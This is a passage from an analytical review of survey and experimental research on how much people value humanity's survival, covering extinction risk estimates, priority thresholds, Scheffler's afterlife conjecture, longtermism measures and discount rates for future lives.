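| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Once the numbers reached billions, people slightly preferred the smaller civilisation even when everyone was happy. Ratings for neutral lives fell in much the same way, so most of the decline seems to reflect a dislike of very large populations rather than a view about happiness. The median participant said the ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, which is very close to the size of Coleman's long humanity and far below the size of the short one.

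Caviola and colleagues told participants that overcrowding would not be a problem and that several Earth-like planets would be available. They excluded people who didn't accept this, but several of the remaining participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. Coleman's participants could easily have had the same worry. On the other hand, Caviola's participants may have assumed that other humans lived elsewhere, in which case 1.5 million was not their ideal size for all of humanity.

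Coleman's test would be more convincing with smaller numbers, such as 1,000 people at a time for 300,000 years against 1 million for 300 years. The person-years are again equal, but now the short humanity is the one close to the size people like. Anyone who still chose the long one would be doing so despite its size. (A thousand people might sound too few to survive, so participants would have to accept that they would.)

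The comparison has other difficulties besides population size. Three hundred years is about ten generations, near enough for people to think of their own descendants. Also, a billion people face extinction at the end of the short humanity, compared with a million at the end of the long one. Cholbi (2015) argues in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* that dismay at human extinction could be sympathy for the last generation, who would watch their projects fail and their loved ones die. Coleman and colleagues stipulated equal happiness, but participants may not have fully believed it.

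A longer history also leaves more time for discoveries and art. In an American survey by Coleman and colleagues, people rated possible reasons why extinction would be bad. The strongest were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Progress is distinct from both welfare and survival. In *A good exit*, Handfield distinguishes the view that it is good in itself for the species to last longer from the view that this is useful for some other end unrelated to anyone's welfare. For example, someone who wants humanity to last long enough to finish physics wants the knowledge for its own sake and the species' survival only as a means to it.

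The long-versus-large result is therefore a reason to doubt that people care only about welfare, but it isn't yet good evidence that they want humanity to continue for its own sake.

### Scheffler's conjecture

Coleman and colleagues suggested that people prefer humanity to last a long time because knowing that it will continue gives them a greater sense of personal meaning. They planned a follow-up study to test this, but no results seem to have appeared. The idea has a longer history in philosophy, where its best-known defence is Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012). By "afterlife" he means that other people will go on living after we die.

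He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects most people to feel profound dismay and to lose interest in much of what they do. He thinks few would be unconcerned because they wouldn't be there to see it, and few would add up the joy and suffering the asteroid would prevent to decide whether to welcome it.

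Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only until the asteroid struck. The same would be true of much political activism, construction and environmental work. People would probably be less keen to have children. Artists and scholars might carry on, but many of them work for an audience that would soon be gone. He thinks comfort and pleasure would be affected least.

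Much of the dismay in this doomsday case could come from the violent deaths of loved ones, so Scheffler adds an infertility case from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the people now alive. Scheffler finds it plausible that apathy and despair would be widespread. In the novel, even sex loses its appeal, and the narrator struggles to enjoy books, food and music. Scheffler is less sure that people would lose these pleasures, but he suggests that their idea of a good life may depend on seeing it as part of a continuing human history.

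His *afterlife conjecture* is more modest than the novel's scenario. It holds that if humanity were about to die out, people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

He concludes from this that people's selfishness has limits. People know that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, yet they don't regard this as a catastrophe or give up their work. If they would despair on learning that nobody would come after them, then in some respects the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to them than their own survival does.

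### What the critics expect to survive

Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, two philosophers who commented on the lectures, doubted that so much would be lost. According to Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Frankfurt thought that things people value for their own sake would keep their value. For example, a painter could get enormous satisfaction from a marvellous painting even if nobody would be left to admire it a month after her death.

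Altshuler sides with Scheffler here, arguing that a person can still believe philosophy is worthwhile but have no motivation to write any more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink undiscovered soon after Frankfurt dies, and doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time there writing a reply to Scheffler. But on the island Frankfurt would lack living readers as well as future ones. Altshuler recognises that Frankfurt could answer that the example shows only that writers need an audience, and that contemporaries might be enough.

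Some projects might even seem more worthwhile in an infertile world. Altshuler's example is protecting the African rhino from humans. The work would be needed only until people died out, and the rhinos would then be safe from them for good. In the doomsday case, saving the rhinos would be pointless.

Altshuler rejects Scheffler's conclusion about selfishness because the comparison behind it is unfair. People have always known that they will die, so they choose projects that suit a mortal life, including projects that others can finish. But they make their plans assuming that humanity will continue, so learning that it is about to end would upset those plans. A fair comparison would be an immortal who suddenly learned that he was going to die, and his projects would presumably collapse too. Scheffler replies to a similar objection that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation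 would lack confidence in their activities from the start. That is possible, but it is another guess about how people would react.

Altshuler goes further and argues that concern for humanity's future is a concern for personal survival, since people want to leave traces of themselves and need someone to leave them to. If he is right, many people who appear to care about humanity really want some trace of themselves to survive.

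### Has anyone tested the conjecture?

Scheffler is a little too pessimistic when he concedes that guesses about such reactions are "of questionable reliability and in any case impossible to verify". A researcher could ask people to list what they spend their time on, tell half of them to imagine that humanity will die out with their own generation, and have everyone rate how worthwhile each activity would be. No one appears to have done this. Schubert's sterilisation version came close to the infertility case, but participants judged how bad the outcome would be, not whether their own lives would lose their point.

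Even a well-run experiment would measure only what people expect to feel, and they may underestimate how well they would adapt. Scheffler himself mentions an argument by the philosopher Dan Moller, based on evidence that people recover surprisingly well from the death of a spouse. If people can adjust to that, they might also adjust to being the last generation.

The nearest thing to a behavioural test is a study of the online game *ArcheAge*. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 270 million records of player actions from a trial of the game, at the end of which the company was going to delete all player data. As the end approached, players largely stopped developing their characters, completing far fewer quests and gaining far fewer levels. A few players became more likely to do antisocial things, such as killing other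 players' characters, but there was no general breakdown in behaviour.

This fits the least controversial part of Scheffler's view, that people stop working towards goals they can no longer enjoy or complete. It gives little support to the more ambitious suggestion that a coming end takes the pleasure out of everything else. The game also didn't separate a player's own end from everyone else's, which is what makes the conjecture interesting. All the characters disappeared at the same moment, so the players' loss of interest might have been entirely about themselves. Players could also log off and return to a world that was not ending.

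Lifshin and colleagues found that thoughts of symbolic immortality made believers in a soul resist predictions of humanity's end, so these attitudes may be connected with a wish to live on in some form. PsyPost reports that the comparison groups in the last of the four studies thought about their own death or severe dental pain, which means an unpleasant thought alone probably doesn't explain the effect. But that study had only 144 participants, and psychologists have had trouble repeating other experiments that use reminders of death.

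A better test would be to study people who expect the world to end, such as those in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* who thought it would happen in their lifetime. Researchers could ask whether these people find their work, or raising children, less worthwhile than otherwise similar people do. But many of them presumably also expect a life after death, and Scheffler's claims are primarily about people who don't. The useful group would be nonreligious people who expect humanity to die out soon, and there may not be many of them.

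### How much each explanation would count

An individualist can count a wish for humanity to continue without knowing why people have it. Extinction would frustrate both a person who wants humanity to last for its own sake and a cancer researcher who feels that her work would be pointless if humanity ended. The reason for the wish affects how much weight it gets, and in which circumstances.

Cholbi points out that few people would want humanity to continue regardless of how badly future generations lived. Someone who wants humanity to survive only because she expects people to be happy should want the opposite if evidence shows they will be miserable. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake would still have a reason to want it, though her wish to prevent suffering might outweigh that reason.

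The researcher's wish for humanity to continue could be very strong, because so much of what she cares about depends on it. The wish also concerns her own life, so even a desire theorist who ignores other-regarding preferences might give it some weight. But if she wants humanity to continue only so that her research will save lives, an individualist who has counted her wish for the research to succeed has already counted this wish too.

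It also matters whether she needs humanity to have a future or only needs to believe that it has one. If an unforeseen disaster killed everyone the day after she died, she would have found her work meaningful to the end. On the standard desire theory, she would still have lost something if she wanted to help patients who then never came, but not if she only wanted to feel that her work mattered.

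The timing of extinction makes the biggest difference. Handfield argues that extinction mainly harms the last generations, whose projects it cuts short. He says that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. Similarly, extinction in fifty years could ruin the researcher's life's work, while extinction in fifty thousand years would hardly affect it. A wish for humanity to continue for its own sake need not weaken the further away extinction is. This is why the missing follow-up to the long-versus-large study would be useful. If people want humanity to last mainly because that gives their own lives meaning, three hundred years might be nearly enough, and an individualist would have little reason to give much weight to the other 299,700 years.

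## What would people give up to prevent extinction?

Rating extinction as very bad doesn't show what people would give up to prevent it. Coleman and colleagues studied this mainly by asking how likely extinction would have to be before society should make preventing it the top priority.

### Five per cent and thirty per cent

They also asked people how likely they thought human extinction was, as a percentage. The 2024 question specified the next 100 years. The median American answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2024, and the median Chinese answer was 15%. Coleman and colleagues had expected the Chinese figure to be lower, because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more optimistic about the future. But the two countries may not differ. The gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), the averages were close (20% for the 2022 Americans and 22.5%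 for the Chinese), and the Chinese question was about "this century" rather than the next 100 years.

The researchers then asked the 2022 American respondents and the Chinese respondents how likely extinction would have to be this century to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median threshold was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, again with no significant difference. About 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese set a threshold above their own estimate of the likelihood, so by their own standards extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority.

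These answers put a rough number on how bad people think extinction is. Suppose someone ranks problems by multiplying how bad each one is by how likely it is. Let *H* be the badness of the worst problem society already has, which is certain, and let *E* be the badness of extinction. Extinction comes first once its probability *p* is high enough that

*p* × *E* > *H*.

A threshold of 30% means *E* = *H*/0.3, so the person thinks extinction is a little over three times as bad as the top problem. If they also think the chance of extinction is 5%, it gets 0.05 × 3.3, or about a sixth, of the top problem's weight, which is a sizeable share for something they consider unlikely. But someone who thought extinction a thousand times as bad as anything society now faces would put it first at a chance of 0.1%, and someone who thought it incomparably bad would put it first even if the chance were tiny.

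The calculation leaves out how much society can reduce the risk. If society could completely fix its worst present problem but remove only a tenth of the risk of extinction, a 30% threshold would imply that extinction is 33 times as bad as that problem. Of the 2022 Americans, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask by how much. Some people may also have set a high threshold because they took "the very highest priority" to mean dropping nearly everything else. Even so, a 30% threshold is very hard to reconcile with treating extinction as incomparably bad.

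### Does the size of the risk matter to people?

In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the threshold with a new group of 1,000 Americans. They first asked some of them how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be for reducing that risk to be the top priority. Then they asked everyone the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in the world. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% among people who had first considered the city and 20% among those who hadn't.

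Both figures are far too high if the badness of a disaster is proportional to the number of deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so on that view, preventing extinction should take priority over saving the city from certain destruction once the chance of extinction reaches about 1 in 8,000. One extra question halved the threshold, so few participants can have had a firm figure in mind.

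Lowering the threshold had no detectable effect on what people wanted society to prioritise. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risks), the two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two months later the team tried teaching. Some of another 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by its stakes, with practice problems about dangers such as volcanoes. Their thresholds and priorities stayed almost exactly where the untrained group's were. The training did lower their estimate of the chance of extinction, from a median of 12% to 5%. So the trained group thought the risk less than half as large and gave it the same priority. (Perhaps they also took the stakes more seriously, and the two changes cancelled out.)

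*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, which surveyed 395 Americans in July 2018, also found only a weak correlation (0.18) between how likely people thought extinction was in the next 100 years and how much priority they wanted the government to give to preventing it. Differences in one account for about 3% of the differences in the other.

If people's priorities barely change with probability, few people can be doing anything like the multiplication above. "Three times as bad" follows from their answers, but they probably don't believe it.

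### Extinction against other problems

How highly people rank extinction prevention depends heavily on what they compare it with. When shown no alternatives, 63% of the 185 Americans surveyed in 2022 agreed that it should be the very highest priority. But 71% of the same people set thresholds that imply it should not be, so at least a third of the sample did both.

In 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by how important it was for society to prioritise them. Extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32. It was below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. But people disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if everyone had placed it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others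 near the bottom. This split matters more than the average to an individualist, who counts how strongly people care as well as how many do.

Even the order of people's priorities changed between surveys. In January 2023, both groups leaned slightly towards extinction prevention over the current issues. In March 2023, on a similar scale, both groups leaned the other way, averaging about −0.7. The participants came from the same online pool. However, January's participants had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, and their question used the phrase "the entire human population being killed". In March, the researchers used the more abstract word "extinction" and had people estimate its probability first. Either change might be enough to reverse the result.

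The Americans surveyed in 2022 also said what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risks. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought the world spends now. By comparison, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* puts the cost of the American response to Covid-19, in lost economic activity, at about 4% of GDP. But participants were not allocating their own money, and they did not have to say what the world should stop buying.

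People are also bad at dividing a budget among existential threats. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats to humanity. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. Humanity has to survive all three threats, so the chances of surviving each one multiply, and money often does the most good against the deadliest threat. For example, if humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%). Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive.

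The researchers had told participants what to aim for, so these were mistakes in calculation and don't measure how much they cared. But the same habit of giving every cause a share could lead someone with no strong view to answer "11%".

### One in twenty, or one in fifteen million?

Several surveys have found estimates of about 5% for the risk of human extinction. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* found median estimates of 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts in a 2022 tournament gave a median of 6% for extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1%. The median in the Institute's companion survey of 912 college graduates was 5%, so the public seems to agree with the experts.

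The agreement disappeared when the Institute changed the answer format. It asked members of the same sample again, but first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and had them fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. The Institute introduced the examples and the new format together, so the examples may have lowered the answers as much as the format did.

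| Who answered | How they answered | Median chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2018 (*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*) | Typed a percentage | 5% in 100 years |
| Americans, 2022 and 2024 (Coleman and colleagues) | Percentage | 5% in 100 years |
| Americans without training, March 2023 (Coleman and colleagues) | Percentage | 12% this century |
| Chinese, February 2023 (Coleman and colleagues) | Percentage | 15% this century |
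| College graduates (Forecasting Research Institute) | Percentage | 5% by 2100 |
| Some of the same graduates | "1 in *X*", after examples | 1 in 15 million by 2100 |

Results can vary widely even when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two 2017 surveys in which Spencer Greenberg asked groups of more than 200 people the same question about the next 50 years. The median answer was 1% in one group and 0.00001% in the other. The answer options also matter. When Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four countries in 2013, 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, but the lowest available answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

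People tend to feel confident in these answers. In the 2018 survey, they rated their confidence in their 100-year estimate from 0 to 100, and the most common rating was 100. Yet 49 of them said, unprompted, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. One reader of the survey suggested this may be because someone who types "1%" means "very unlikely" and is quite sure of that.

Estimates for AI also vary widely. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, cite an earlier American survey in which the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 15%, three times the usual median for extinction from all causes, but the most common answer was about 1%. The Institute's college graduates estimated the AI risk at 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other. In summer 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to list the three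 most likely causes of extinction, and 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, and 9% AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that supplied a list of causes, about 17% picked AI.

This makes the gap between 5% and 30% harder to interpret. People gave both figures as percentages, and nobody appears to have asked for the threshold in the "1 in *X*" format. If the threshold fell by the same factor as the estimates did, 30% would become 1 in 2.5 million, and by the earlier calculation extinction would be 2.5 million times as bad as society's worst present problem. The "three times as bad" figure is therefore nearly worthless as a measure of how strongly people feel. It is safer to conclude only that most people place their estimate below their threshold, so they think extinction matters but should not come first.

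### A game that can end in extinction

Behaviour with real money on the line might say more than percentages do. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, had people choose 100 times between two lotteries:

- **Safe:** a 50% chance of 1p, otherwise nothing.
- **Risky:** a 47.5% chance of 10p, a 47.5% chance of nothing, and a 5% chance of "extinction".

After extinction, a mushroom cloud replaced the player's piggy bank, and the player had to click through the remaining rounds without earning anything. Players kept their earlier winnings in the Keep version but lost them in the Lose version. Everyone knew the odds and the number of rounds, and played 20 practice rounds first. Of the 196 people who signed up, 157 passed the researchers' checks, 90 in the Keep version and 67 in the Lose version.

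In the Keep version, a player who wants the most money should play safe for the first 56 rounds and take the risk in the last 44. A risky round pays 4.75p on average and a safe one 0.5p, so taking the risk gains 4.25p but carries a 5% chance of losing the rest of the game. Since 5% of 85p is 4.25p, the risk is worth taking only when the rest of the game is worth less than 85p, which happens only in the last 44 rounds. Only about 10% of players using this strategy (0.95⁴⁴) would reach the end.

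In the Lose version, players also risk the money they have already won, which roughly reverses the plan. They should gamble early, while they have won little, and then become more careful. About 67% would survive.

Participants understood the difference, making risky choices more often over time in the Keep version and less often in the Lose version. In the Lose version 57% survived, not significantly different from the 67% expected under ideal play. Maier and colleagues were struck by how closely people's choices followed a strategy that takes a computer to work out. In the Keep version 23% survived, more than twice the rate expected under ideal play, so they concluded that those players were too cautious.

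The timing of players' risky choices complicates that conclusion. The researchers estimate that 47% of choices around round 50 of the Keep version were risky, when the best strategy was still to take no risks. Players took too few risks overall, but they took many of them while they still had half the game to lose. This looks more like a general dislike of the extinction lottery than care for the future in particular.

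The game shows that people can take a lost future into account when it is their own and they can see how many rounds remain. This is weak evidence against the idea that people ignore humanity's future because they can't think about such losses. But the game can't show how much they care about humanity's future, because even someone who cared about nobody else would have a reason to play well. The best strategy in the Keep version earns a little over £1 on average, all of which goes to the player, in addition to a fixed $1.50 for taking part.

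Players also experienced extinction in the practice rounds and then started again, whereas, as Maier and colleagues note, anyone who can think about the probability of real extinction has never experienced it. A version in which the winnings went to later participants, and extinction stopped the payments to everyone still to come, would at least involve other people's futures.

### What people would pay

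No survey appears to have asked people how much they would pay to prevent human extinction, from AI or any other cause. There is therefore no test of whether people would pay more to remove a larger risk, and no measure of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually would.

The closest studies concern dangers smaller than extinction. In *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, Himmler, van Exel and colleagues (2020) asked people in six European countries what they would pay for a system meant to make them safer from epidemics and contaminated food. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2026) used an experiment to measure willingness to pay to eliminate a catastrophic loss. In both studies, a person could value the protection highly without caring what happens after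 her death.

Economists have instead calculated what people ought to be willing to pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that American policymakers use. Such figures usually come from small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up at least 70% of a year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With other values for one assumption, the planner would give up almost everything, or never build the AI at all.

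Neither calculation is evidence of what people want for humanity. The planner's preferences are assumptions in a model, and the $100,000 is what a person would pay for their own survival, so it would be the same if nobody cared about humanity's future.

The calculation makes the survey answers look odd. Suppose an American with 40 years to live really believes that extinction has a 5% chance of happening in the next 100 years, spread evenly. Her own chance of dying in it is about 2%. On the policymakers' figure, avoiding that would be worth $200,000 to her, before counting her children or anyone else. Yet Coleman's participants ranked extinction prevention below law and order. Most said that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, so they probably didn't rank it low because they thought little could be done. It seems more likely that they didn't believe "5%" in a way that would lead them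 to act. If so, the low ranking is weaker evidence that they don't care about humanity's survival than it first appears, because people won't make sacrifices to prevent a danger they don't take seriously, however much they would hate it to happen.

The same doubt applies to AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but agreeing didn't require them to give anything up. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. People may care more about their jobs than about extinction, or they may find unemployment easier to believe in.

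A payment survey could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could tell people the size of the risk, ask whether they would pay a yearly tax to reduce it, and randomly vary the size of the reduction to see whether people would pay more for a larger one. They would also need a version in which humanity dies out painlessly in two hundred years, so that participants' own survival doesn't affect their answers. People would probably still overstate how much they would pay. As a partial check, the researchers could give each participant $20 to keep or donate to work on preventing extinction, though someone who kept the money might only doubt that the work would succeed.

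## How far ahead does concern for future generations reach?

Most surveys about "future generations" don't specify which generations, so they show little about how far ahead people's concern reaches. Someone who would pay to prevent extinction in her grandchildren's lifetime might pay nothing to prevent it two hundred years from now.

The largest set of answers comes from *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024), which pooled four Eurobarometer opinion surveys conducted for the European Commission from 2009 to 2011. Interviewers asked 109,513 people in 34 countries whether "we need to reform to benefit future generations", even if that meant "making some sacrifices now". More than 70% agreed in every country except Lithuania, where between 50% and 60% did, and Latvia, where 48% did.

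Agreement was only weakly related to people's politics, age or social standing. Its correlation was 0.03 with right-wing politics and 0.07 with age. The closest measure to income in these surveys was where people placed themselves on a ladder of social standing. That had a correlation of 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people's answers. The same researchers put similar statements to 3,558 Americans in four online samples. Income was almost unrelated to their answers (0.04). Conservatives felt somewhat less responsible for future generations (−0.21), but the political divide was about twice as large on responsibility for reducing climate change (−0.45).

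This could mean that people of all kinds care about those who come after them, or that the statement is too vague to disagree with. The European question didn't mention any specific reform or sacrifice, and "we" could mean the government or the rich. In the years after the financial crisis, a conservative could agree while thinking of the national debt, and a socialist while thinking of schools. Age and politics also can't explain much disagreement when nearly everyone agrees.

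Results from older Eurobarometers varied much more. In surveys from 1988 and 2008, which covered 41,899 people, the share who wanted to protect the environment for the sake of future generations ranged from 25% to 79%. In one study, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations, while in the other, people chose from a list of reasons for dealing with climate change. Many people will choose a good reason from a list even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Unprompted mentions are probably the better sign of a real preference, since Converse found that people who raised a topic themselves gave much more stable answers about it.

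There is little evidence here about intensity. In one of the American samples, 395 people also reported how much they gave to charity each month. Those who felt more responsible for future generations reported greener habits, but their donations were at most slightly larger. (Most charities don't work for future generations, so this is only a weak test.)

### A thousand years or a million

The Longtermism Beliefs Scale specifies dates. Longtermism is a philosophy that calls for equal concern for present and future people. The scale has seven statements based on the writings of longtermism's leading advocates. People rate their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100, once for each of four dates: 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. Researchers classify someone as a "longtermist" if they score above 75 for 1,000 years and no lower for any of the later dates.

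Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, gave the scale to 771 Americans from Prolific, and 185 (24%) qualified as longtermists. The longtermists averaged 93 and everyone else averaged 49, so the average for the whole sample was about 59.

The 24% figure can leave out people who care about the distant future. A participant who scored 70 at every distance would count as a non-longtermist, even though she cares as much about the year one million as about the year 3000. So would one who scored 100 for the first date and 99 for the last. The figure could also include people who gave the questions little thought, since anyone who moved every slider to 80 would qualify. The sample consisted of volunteers who leaned left, so the figure for the whole country could well be different.

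A high score also doesn't show that a person wants there to be future people. Syropoulos and colleagues describe high scorers as believing that "future people deserve moral rights and that we can influence their lives", which combines a moral judgement with a prediction. Someone can think that future people would matter as much as we do without minding whether any exist.

Still, the scale seems to measure more than a willingness to agree with noble-sounding statements. In earlier studies that Syropoulos and colleagues cite, longtermists gave more than other people to charities that benefit future generations, and put more mental effort into tasks that help those generations. But longtermists also show more concern for present-day outsiders, animals and rainforests, so they may simply be generous toward anyone or anything a researcher mentions. And they care more than others about leaving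 a good legacy, averaging 5.57 against 4.86 on a 7-point measure. Nobody can expect to be remembered in a million years, so the scale probably measures, in part, concern for much nearer times.

### Dividing resources over five centuries

People who have to divide resources between generations can't give every generation the top score. Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, surveyed 1,615 adults in Sweden. The researchers asked participants how many children they had or planned to have, and told them roughly how many descendants to expect over the next 250 years. Participants then divided a fixed amount of imaginary resources among people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500.

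On average, people gave the most to the present and less to each later date. The best-fitting curve has an extra drop between the present and all later dates, followed by a steady decline, but it fitted only slightly better than a curve without the extra drop. It explained 46% of the variation in the answers, so people differed a lot in how they divided the resources.

Respondents may give less to the year 2500 even if they care just as much about people then. They may expect future people to be much richer than we are, or think that money spent well today will do future people more good than money set aside. The resources were also imaginary, so respondents gave up nothing by being generous.

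The researchers also tested whether the exercise changed people's views on climate policy. Half of the participants did it before rating four policies that would make flights, food, fuel and clothing more expensive, and the other half did it afterwards. Those who did it first supported the policies more, by about 0.4 points on a 10-point scale, though the effect on the flight policy alone was not statistically significant. People seem to have some concern for later generations that they don't usually think about, and prompting them to think about it changed their views on these policies only slightly.

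### What a discount rate does to distant lives

Economists describe how value declines with time by using a discount rate. If the rate is *r* per year, saving a life in *t* years is worth the following fraction of saving a life today:

value = 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*

At an annual discount rate of 3%, a life saved in 100 years is worth 1/1.03^100, or about one-nineteenth, of a life saved now. A life saved in 500 years is worth about 1/2,600,000 as much. After roughly 770 years, saving eight billion people would count for less than saving one person today. Anyone who really valued lives this way would have almost no interest in whether humanity lasted for millennia.

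People can discount the future without caring less about those who live in it, for example because they doubt that a promised benefit will ever arrive. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that the risk of extinction is itself a reason to discount, since nobody can benefit from anything after humanity dies out. However, that reason is weak at the level of risk people usually report. A 5% chance of extinction each century lowers the value of a life saved in 100 years by 5%, and of one saved in 500 years by only 23%.

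The best-known attempt to measure the public's discount rate produced far steeper declines. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. A typical question described two pollution programmes that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers varied the numbers and the delay to work out how many future lives the median respondent would need in exchange for one life today.

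| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

(Cropper and colleagues compounded continuously, so their rates are slightly lower than the formula above would give.)

The yearly rate falls as the delay grows, so it is very hard to say how these people would value lives further in the future. If the rate stayed at its 100-year level, one life today would equal 44^5, or about 165 million, lives in 500 years. But Cropper and colleagues fitted a curve on which the rate keeps falling, so that one life today equals about *t*^0.8 lives in *t* years. That curve gives 40 lives at 100 years, close to the actual answer of 44, and only about 140 at 500 years. At 500 years, these two reasonable ways of extending the same answers differ by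 a factor of more than a million.

Many respondents didn't seem to weigh the numbers. Nearly half (47%) preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century, and about 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991) reported that in the Washington area, the share choosing to save lives now stayed at about 44% whether the alternative would save 1,000 or 15,000 people in 50 years.

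The reasons people gave explain some of this. In Maryland, 47% of those who always chose the present said that future lives would be "saved some other way". They thought nobody would die as a result of their choice, so their answers don't show how much they value later lives. But leaving them out only lowered the average rate over 25 years from about 8% to 6.5%. Others said that the future was uncertain or that one should live day by day, and the second reason does sound like caring less about later people.

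### The same lives, described as generations

In 2003, Shane Frederick tested whether results like these depended on the wording of the question. He gave 401 people different versions and found that the implied discount rate varied widely, because only some wordings made people think of things such as uncertainty. In many versions, people showed no preference for the present generation.

One version offered two programmes that would each save 300 lives, as Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) recount in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* The first saved all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The second saved 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Suppose a life in the next generation is worth a fraction *w* of a life in one's own, and a life in the generation after that is worth *w*². Then the second programme is worth

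100 + 100*w* + 100*w*²,

which is less than 300 whenever *w* is less than 1. Anyone who discounts later generations at all should therefore choose the first programme. But 80% chose the second, which taken literally means a discount rate of zero or less.

A choice of equal shares probably shouldn't be taken too literally, because equal shares look fair and people may pick them without thinking about what a later life is worth. (Elga and colleagues found the same habit when people divided money between threats to humanity.) Graham and colleagues worried about this in their own British survey, which interviewed a random sample of households face to face. They ran one version with an equal option, then replaced that option with one that favoured later generations. Every policy saved six million lives in total.

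| Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generation (millions) | With equal option | Without equal option |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 54% | not offered |
| 1, 2, 3 | not offered | 51% |

The rest said they had no preference. Removing the equal option moved some people towards their own generation, but 73% still chose a policy that favoured later generations. Cropper's respondents would be expected to do the opposite. If generations are 25 years apart, their median exchange rates make the first policy worth 3 + 2/6 + 1/11, or about 3.4 million lives today, and the last worth 1 + 2/6 + 3/11, or about 1.6 million.

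The surveys were done in different countries two decades apart, but the wording is a likelier explanation for such a large difference. "25 years from now" invites people to think about new technology and broken promises, while "your children's generation" makes them think of their children, most of whom are already alive. The blog post *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that discounting later years also discounts the welfare of younger people living now. A discount of 3% a year counts the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, which few parents would accept if it were put to them in those words.

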